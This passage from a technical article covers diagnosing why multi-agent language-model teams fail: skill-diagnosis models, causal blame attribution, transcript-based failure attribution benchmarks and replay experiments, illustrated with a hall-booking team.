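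### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of one configuration should not be counted as separate respondents, because they share the same models, prompts and tools and so have the same skill profile. An evaluator who runs 20 configurations 50 times each has 20 respondents rather than 1,000, which is far below Sen and Cohen's minimum of 500. Repeating a task also adds no new row to the Q-matrix.

Repeated runs give a more precise pass rate for one configuration on one task. How much this improves the diagnosis depends on whether errors are random. If the slip and guess rates in the six-task design are 0.2 and runs are independent, taking the majority result of five runs lowers both rates to 0.058 and raises the share of correct profiles from 56 to 87 percent. If a configuration instead gets the same result on a task every time, the extra runs add no information and the share stays at 56 percent.

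A hierarchical model allows for both kinds of error. Each configuration has its own pass rate π on each task, and these rates vary around the value that the skill profile predicts:

passes in n runs ~ Binomial(n, π)

π ~ Beta(m × (1/ρ − 1), (1 − m) × (1/ρ − 1))

Here *m* is 1 − s if the configuration has every required skill and *g* otherwise. The correlation ρ (rho) is 0 if runs differ only by chance and approaches 1 if a configuration always gets the same result. For estimating *m*, the value of *n* runs in independent results is

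n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, ten runs are worth 2.7 independent results and 100 runs are worth 3.3. The table shows how much different results increase the odds that communication is missing, with slip and guess rates of 0.1:

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by, if runs are independent | Odds multiplied by, if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One failed run of Relay | 9 | 9 |
| Relay passed in 2 of 10 runs | 531,441 | 9.3 |
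| Relay passed in 20 of 100 runs | About 10⁵⁷ | 12.7 |
| Three different relay tasks, each passed in 2 of 10 runs | About 10¹⁷ | 792 |

With ρ at 0.3, a configuration that communicates well may still have a weakness specific to Relay, perhaps because it misreads one instruction. Two more relay tasks that don't share the flaw can rule that out, which another 90 runs can't do.

The evaluator can estimate ρ from how often two runs of the same configuration on the same task disagree:

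ρ = 1 − (share of pairs that disagree) ÷ (2m(1 − m))

Astra 6.2 passed 68.2 percent of single runs in Barres and colleagues' tests. Over three runs per task, it passed some and failed others on 34 percent of tasks. Two of the three pairs of runs disagree on each of those tasks, so 22.7 percent of all pairs disagree, which gives a ρ of 0.48. This is probably too high for a diagnosis model, because it includes differences in difficulty between tasks that giving each task its own slip rate would account for.

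The same formula applies to configurations that share a base model. If 30 configurations run on three base models, ten on each, and their results have a correlation of 0.5 within each base model, they provide only as much information about a slip rate as about 5.5 independent configurations. The analyst can add a separate effect for each base model, but three base models are too few to show how much base models vary. A few configurations on a fourth base model would probably add more information than ten new prompts for the first three.

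### Could one general ability explain the results?

If teams that use stronger base models are better at everything, describing them by three separate skills may be unnecessarily complicated. Matthias von Davier and Shelby Haberman made this objection to a diagnosis model for skills that people learn in a fixed order. Templin and Bradshaw (2013), in *The Use and Misuse of Psychometric Models*, quote their view that "less complex models or alternative specifications" regularly fit the data as well or better.

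The dispute concerned an English proficiency examination with three skills. Four of the eight possible profiles had few examinees or none, and people seemed to master the skills in sequence. That leaves only four profiles, such as (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and von Davier and Haberman argued that the number of skills mastered gives the same information as the profile. A one-dimensional model did fit that examination best.

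Templin and Bradshaw accept this result for the examination but not for diagnosis in general. It did not surprise them, because the examination originally used a single scale. They also point out that three skills have six possible orders, and a score of two does not show which two skills a person has. That is a good reason to keep the names of the skills, but it does not show that the data contain more than one dimension, because the score determines the profile once the order is known.

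The *higher-order DINA model* accommodates both views. Each configuration has a general ability θ, and the chance of having skill *k* rises with it:

P(αₖ = 1 | θ) = σ(λₖ + λθ)

The number λₖ is higher for more common skills, and λ sets how strongly all the skills depend on general ability θ. Results depend on θ only through the skills. Two configurations with the same θ can have different skill profiles, which a single-ability model does not allow.

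Repeated runs can help test whether a single ability explains the results. If it does, and more ability never lowers the pass rate, a configuration with a higher pass rate than another on one task can't have a lower one on a second. Suppose configuration A passes Schedule in 9 of 10 runs and Relay in 2 of 10, while configuration B passes Schedule in 3 of 10 and Relay in 9 of 10. Chance alone would rarely produce either difference, so together they are strong evidence against a single ability. But 20 configurations make 190 pairs, and a search through that many could find a reversal by chance, so the evaluator should confirm any reversal with new runs.

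A reversal could still come from a quirk of Relay. The evaluator can check this by leaving out a task and predicting its result from the others. Suppose a configuration passes P, B and PB but fails C and PC. With error rates of 0.1 and equally common profiles, DINA gives it an 11 percent chance of passing CB. A single-ability model would predict about 60 percent if the tasks are equally difficult, because the configuration passed three of five. The three columns are useful if the skill model predicts such results better across configurations. Otherwise, a single score is enough, and a stronger base model is a more sensible fix than a new message format.

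Neither test can work if every configuration has all the skills or none, because the two models then describe the same two groups.

### Choosing the next task from the results so far

An evaluator who cannot afford every task for every configuration can choose each one in light of the earlier results. One rule picks the task with the highest expected variance in its pass rate:

value of a task = sum over profiles of P(profile | results so far) × (pass rate for the profile − expected pass rate)²

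This is the discrimination index used to check Q-matrices, with the probabilities for one configuration in place of the population shares. For the configuration with results 101000 and an error rate of 0.1, a second planning task and a second belief task each have a value of 0.148. Another PB task has a value of 0.139, while another communication task has only 0.008 because the configuration almost certainly lacks that skill. A nonparametric rule instead picks any task on which the two closest profiles have different ideal results.

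Nájera, Sorrel and colleagues (2025), in *Variable-Length Cognitive Diagnostic Computerized Adaptive Testing in Small-Scale Assessments*, simulated this kind of testing with a bank of 300 tasks. Before testing, some methods estimated their error rates from a calibration sample of 25, 50 or 100 respondents. The test stopped when one profile had a probability of at least 80 percent and at least three tasks had covered each skill. The table gives the average number of tasks and the share of correct profiles for three skills:

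| Model | Calibration sample | Error rates 0.1 to 0.3 | Error rates 0.2 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINA | 25 | 6.9 tasks, 65.7% | 7.8 tasks, 46.8% |
| DINA | 100 | 7.5 tasks, 83.6% | 10.5 tasks, 73.0% |
| Restricted DINA | 25 to 100 | 10.0 tasks, 88.1% | 19.8 tasks, 82.7% |
| Restricted DINA with a prior | None | 12.1 tasks, 91.2% | 19.0 tasks, 77.5% |
| DINA with the true rates | – | 7.8 tasks, 92.0% | 11.8 tasks, 85.5% |

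When calibrated on a small sample, DINA uses fewer tasks because it stops too early. Restricted DINA needs more tasks but reaches the intended 80 percent, and it works almost equally well with 25 and 100 calibration respondents. Without a calibration sample, restricted DINA estimates φ from the one respondent taking the test. An exact match after the first few tasks would then give φ = 0 and complete certainty, so the version in the table uses a Beta(1.5, 2.5) prior. The rule of three tasks per skill also keeps the test from ending too soon.

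These results are probably optimistic for agent teams, since every simulated respondent followed DINA and the Q-matrix contained no errors. An engineer can also stop testing once a single missing skill is nearly certain, before the complete profile is known. For the configuration with the results 101000, no complete profile is more than 32 percent probable, but the probability that it lacks communication is already 99 percent at an error rate of 0.1. The engineer can repair communication at once and test planning and belief tracking afterwards.

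A bank of 300 tasks with reliable Q-matrix rows takes a lot of work to build, but versions of one kind of task could supply most of the bank. Forty hall problems, each in the seven versions that require at least one skill, would make 280 tasks. To keep the results independent, each configuration should attempt only one version of any problem.

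## Finding the cause of a single failed run

Suppose many runs have shown that a configuration lacks belief tracking, and the team then recommends Hall A again. Given this skill profile, a belief error is likely but not certain, since the planner may have forgotten the date check this time.

The transcript would show whether the plan contained a date check. But a mistake in the transcript may not have caused the failure, since successful runs contain mistakes too. To find out, the engineer can correct the mistake, replay the run from that point, and see whether the team passes.

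### What counts as a cause

The usual definition is counterfactual: a step caused the failure if the run would have succeeded had that step been right. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call such a mistake a *decisive error*. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, then

step t is decisive if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

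If several steps qualify, they choose the earliest.

Which step counts as decisive depends on what happens after it is corrected. Suppose the planner left out the date check, and the writer would have ignored a closure notice anyway. Under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition, later actions are corrected too, so the planner's omission is decisive. But if the writer continues unchanged, it ignores the notice and the team still fails. Correcting only the writer doesn't help either, because without the date check no notice arrives. In that case no single step is decisive, although both agents were at fault.

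*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) solves this problem by allowing a cause to have several parts. A set of omissions caused a team plan to fail if performing all the omitted actions would have made the plan succeed and performing only some of them would not. Each omission in a cause of size k has a *degree of responsibility* of 1/k, or more if it also belongs to a smaller cause. An agent that made m of the k omissions has a responsibility of m/k, so the planner and the writer each have a responsibility of 1/2.

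When the facts are uncertain, an agent's *degree of blame* is its expected responsibility:

blame = sum over possible situations of P(situation) × responsibility in that situation

Alechina and colleagues give the example of a road-building project. One contractor fails to do the preparatory work and also fails to surface the road. A second contractor was supposed to lay cables between those two steps, but couldn't start without the preparatory work. If the second contractor would have turned up had the preparatory work been done, it has no responsibility for the failure. If it wouldn't have, it made one of the three omissions and its responsibility is 1/3. With a 30 percent chance that it wouldn't have turned up, its blame is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. Alechina and colleagues suggest presuming that agents intended to do their tasks unless there is evidence to the contrary, which would reduce the second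 contractor's blame to 0.

Likewise, if the planner never asks the hall team's searcher to check the calendar, the lack of a closure notice is no evidence that the searcher communicates badly. Alechina and colleagues assume that every agent is able to do its task, so to diagnose a skill, the engineer would have to ask whether the searcher *could* have reported the closure, not whether it was willing to.

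### An early method based on contradictory beliefs

Researchers diagnosed agent teams long before agents ran on language models. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes a team of simulated helicopter pilots. In one mission, three pilots had to fly to a waypoint, where two would land while the third scouted ahead. One of the pilots due to land flew on with the scout because its sensor missed the waypoint, and none of the pilots noticed a problem.

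Their system uses a library of the team's plans, with conditions for starting and stopping each one. It diagnoses this failure in four steps:

1. It infers from each helicopter's movements which plan the pilot is following.
2. It compares the plans. Teammates should be following the same team plan, so a difference signals a failure.
3. It infers beliefs from the plans. A pilot still flying the route must believe that it has not reached the waypoint, while one that has just landed must believe that it has.
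4. It looks for contradictions between these beliefs, and here finds one about the waypoint.

In preliminary results, at least 30 percent of reported failures involved a breakdown in the relationships between agents, such as a disagreement about the plan. But you can't always identify the cause from a contradiction between agents' beliefs alone. In another run, a pilot stayed behind because it never received the scout's message. Its beliefs also contradicted its teammates', but under the working definitions the failure was a communication error.

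The method also fails when the whole team is stuck on the same plan. If the scout never finds the enemy, the other two wait indefinitely, and the system detects no disagreement. It can also misdiagnose a failure by inferring the wrong plan. When both waiting pilots missed the scout's message, the system detected the failure but inferred that they were obeying an order to halt.

With language-model agents, an engineer can look for such contradictions more directly, by asking each agent whether Hall A is free on 14 May.

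### Attribution from transcripts

Most recent methods have a language model read the transcript and name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues created the first benchmark for this, Who&When, from 184 failed runs in which 127 agent teams tried to answer questions that required tools such as a web browser. Engineers designed one team, Magentic-One, by hand, and a program generated the others. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled those by discussion.

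Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three methods, mainly with GPT-4o:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half.

The table averages the published accuracies over both kinds of team, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question:

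| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log helped the model identify the agent, but it found the step less often than random choice would. On the longest logs, all three methods had near-zero step accuracy. The results were more useful in aggregate, because each method correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures. That may be enough for an engineer to decide which agent to repair first, although a method that named that agent for every failure would also get this result.

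One reason the step is hard to find is that later agents repeat an earlier agent's error. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, describe how a false fact or a misrouted message can spread through later rounds and hide the original cause. The method in Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, called EMFA, tries to reconstruct this spread:

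1. A language model finds the step where the failure becomes visible, usually the final answer.
2. It converts the log into a graph that links each step producing information to the steps that use it.
3. It follows the links backwards from the failure, then goes forwards again and marks where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress.
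4. It selects up to two candidate steps from the graph and two from the loops.
5. It judges whether correcting each candidate would have prevented the failure, and chooses one.

If the searcher leaves the closure out of its message, EMFA should select that message, because the writer's summary and recommendation only pass the error on. EMFA does not rerun the team, so its last stage is still a judgement by a language model.

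On Who&When, EMFA had the highest step accuracy of the methods Liao and colleagues compared. But for Magentic-One, its lead over the next best method was only two of 58 logs. EMFA also did worse with three newer open-weight models than with GPT-4o, perhaps because its prompts and rules suit GPT-4o.

Newer models do about as well without any such method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave several of them an ordinary prompt:

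| Method | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Prompt, Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |

The percentages for the prompts are consistent with test sets of 28 and 63 logs, about half of the full benchmark, so small differences mean little. In *CatchBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, recent models still missed the decisive step in about half of the failed runs.

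Accuracy figures should also be compared with those of simple rules based on a step's position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step as the cause is right 88 and 96 percent of the time on two parts of the τ-bench benchmark, so a method could score well there without analyzing the failure.

### What models encode about the failing step

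Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models encode the failing step internally even when their answers are wrong. They recorded a model's activations at the end of each step in a transcript, then trained a linear classifier to identify the failing step from them. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the step in 47.6 percent of the logs from generated teams, compared with 14.3 percent for the best prompt.

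Some of the model's attention heads, which control what it focuses on, tended to focus on the failing step, while others had more influence on the answer. Passing the step that the first group focused on to the second group raised the model's own step accuracy to 30.2 percent.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models contain more information about failures than they report. But the classifier, unlike the prompted model, was trained on labelled failures, so it may have learned where experts tend to place the decisive step or which kinds of message they tend to blame. The researchers compared it with prompts but not with a classifier that uses only each step's position, so the gap may overstate how much the model can infer about a new failure.

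### Missing inputs and disagreement between experts

Some attribution errors come from an incomplete record. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that existing benchmarks show only what agents wrote, while developers can also see what each agent received. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, includes both, and full traces improved attribution accuracy by up to 76.5 percent. In the hall example, the writer's input would show whether the closure notice arrived, which distinguishes a communication error from a belief error.

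Experts can disagree about what caused a failure even when they have a complete record. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently examined 289 logs. They marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why and described a better action. They disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases, partly because they had different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expert might expect a team to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code.

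When In and colleagues sampled several answers from a language model, the answers covered many of the experts' different views. They conclude that earlier benchmarks underrated models by accepting only one answer. Accepting several answers also makes the test easier, but their main point, that a failure can have more than one right diagnosis, applies to the hall team. One engineer may blame the planner for leaving out the date check, and another may blame the writer for recommending a hall without asking whether it was free. If either correction would have saved the run, both engineers are right, and choosing the earlier step is only a convention.

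### Testing an explanation by replay

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used replay to label failures automatically. A language model that could see the correct answer proposed a small correction to the first step of a failed run, without giving the solution away. The agent team then continued from that step. If it still failed, the model tried correcting the next step, and so on until a correction led to success. The researchers labelled that step the decisive error.

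They also created failures by *fault injection*. A program corrupted one step of a successful run, and if the team then failed, that step was labelled as the cause. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues used to train an attribution model with 8 billion parameters. Liao and colleagues report that it finds the decisive step in 20.7 percent of Who&When's Magentic-One logs and 37.3 percent of the others. Its feedback improved existing agent teams' performance by 4.8 to 14.2 percent.

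A replay can also succeed by luck. Suppose the decisive error is in step 10, and a team has a 10 percent chance of recovering after any irrelevant correction. The chance that at least one of the first nine replays succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61 percent, so the search would usually stop too early. Fault injection has a similar weakness, since a team may fail for a reason unrelated to the injected error.

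Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for luck with a placebo. They restore a failed run to the state before the chosen step, replace one action, and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action, and calculate

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures by single agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. Grok 4.7 had the best repair score, at 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ranking the models by how often they chose the same step as the others gave a different order, in which GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to first.

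In one of these failures, an agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five runs, compared with one in five for the placebo. Two others made the agent reread an order nine steps before the email, and it then succeeded three times, compared with none for the placebo. A difference that large in that direction would occur by chance about one time in twelve. If it is real, an action can repair a run without correcting the mistake that made it fail. Another model changed a refund just before the email, and the agent failed all five times, although it succeeded three times with the original refund.

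A replay also has to restore the original situation accurately. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when the tool failure rate was 5 percent and in 20 states when it was 20 percent. The saved states omitted the position of the random-number generator, and including it removed the differences.

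This experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final outcomes never differed, so the effect on real diagnoses is unknown. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend first replaying the run unchanged to check that it matches the original. If an engineer can't reproduce a language model's random choices, repeated replays can still show whether the restored and original runs behave alike on average.

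For the hall team, the engineer could insert the closure notice into the writer's input and continue the run from there several times. If the writer usually chooses another hall, the missing notice caused the failure. If it still recommends Hall A, it has a problem with belief tracking too. The notice should appear to come from the searcher, because the source can affect how the writer responds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models flagged a wrong claim far more often when it came from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared as their own reasoning.

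### Scoring the steps of a run

Transcripts and replays can also improve a skill diagnosis. The replays of coding runs in *VERSE* (2026) showed that reading a transcript identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the failing step. The kind of failure is what a skill diagnosis needs. An evaluator can record it by scoring intermediate steps as well as the final answer:

| Approach | What it needs | What it returns |
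|---|---|---|
| Skill diagnosis | Results from many tasks and a Q-matrix | The probability that each skill is missing |
| Reading the transcript | A record of one run, preferably with each agent's inputs | A suspected agent, step and kind of error |
| Replay | A restorable state, a proposed correction and repeated runs | The change in success rate due to the correction |
| Skill diagnosis with scored steps | Results from many tasks, with a scoring rule and a Q-matrix row for each step | The probability that each skill is missing, and the first failed step in each run |

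For Hall, the three steps described earlier would add these rows:

| Step | Planning | Communication | Belief tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The plan includes a date check | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The closure notice reaches the writer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. The writer uses the notice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The *sequential G-DINA model* is a version of G-DINA for steps that happen in order. Each step has its own G-DINA formula, which gives the chance Sₖ that a configuration passes step k after passing all the earlier ones. The chance that a run passes the first k steps and fails the next is

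P(first failure at step k + 1) = S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₖ × (1 − Sₖ₊₁)

The evaluator leaves any later steps unscored.

If the evaluator instead treats the three steps as separate tasks, an early error can distort the whole diagnosis. Without a date check in the plan, the searcher doesn't look at the calendar, so the writer receives no notice and has nothing to use. A configuration that communicates well would pass step 2 90 percent of the time after a good plan, but here it has no chance of passing. This violates local independence, which requires the chance of passing step 2 to be the same in both cases.

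The table shows the probability that each skill is missing after a single run. As before, each skill is present in 80 percent of configurations, independently of the others, and all slip and guess rates are 0.1:

| What the evaluator records | Planning | Communication | Belief tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that Hall failed | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Step 1 passed, step 2 failed, step 3 unscored | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
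| Step 1 failed, later steps unscored | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Step 1 failed, later steps scored as failures | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The last row counts one planning error three times. After three runs like this, the model would put the probability that each skill is missing above 0.99 for all three skills, even if planning is the team's only weakness.

The evaluator learns less about later steps when they are left unscored. A configuration that can't plan, for example, reaches step 2 in only about two of 20 runs. To learn more, the engineer can replay the failed runs with a corrected plan and score the steps that follow.

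The sequential model also assumes that a failed step ends the useful part of the run. If the searcher checks the calendar without being told to, it can still report the closure, and the evaluator should score that message. A more flexible rule scores a step whenever the agent had what it needed to do it.

Some early errors make later steps harder without preventing them. For example, if the plan puts the date check last, the writer may already have noted Hall A as free. The team passes step 1, but its chance of passing step 3 depends on the plan as well as on belief tracking. An evaluator who wants to measure belief tracking could remove the effect of different plans by giving every configuration the same one.

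Step scores from earlier runs can also help an engineer interpret a new failure. Suppose a new transcript shows a good plan but leaves out the agents' inputs, so the engineer can't tell whether the notice reached the writer. In earlier runs with good plans, the notice failed to arrive 10 percent of the time, and the writer ignored it in 60 percent of the runs where it did arrive. The probability that the notice failed to arrive this time is

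0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.16

The writer probably ignored the notice, so the engineer should test the writer first. But the 84 percent probability comes entirely from the earlier runs, so this run shouldn't count as further evidence of poor belief tracking until a replay or a fuller record confirms the error.
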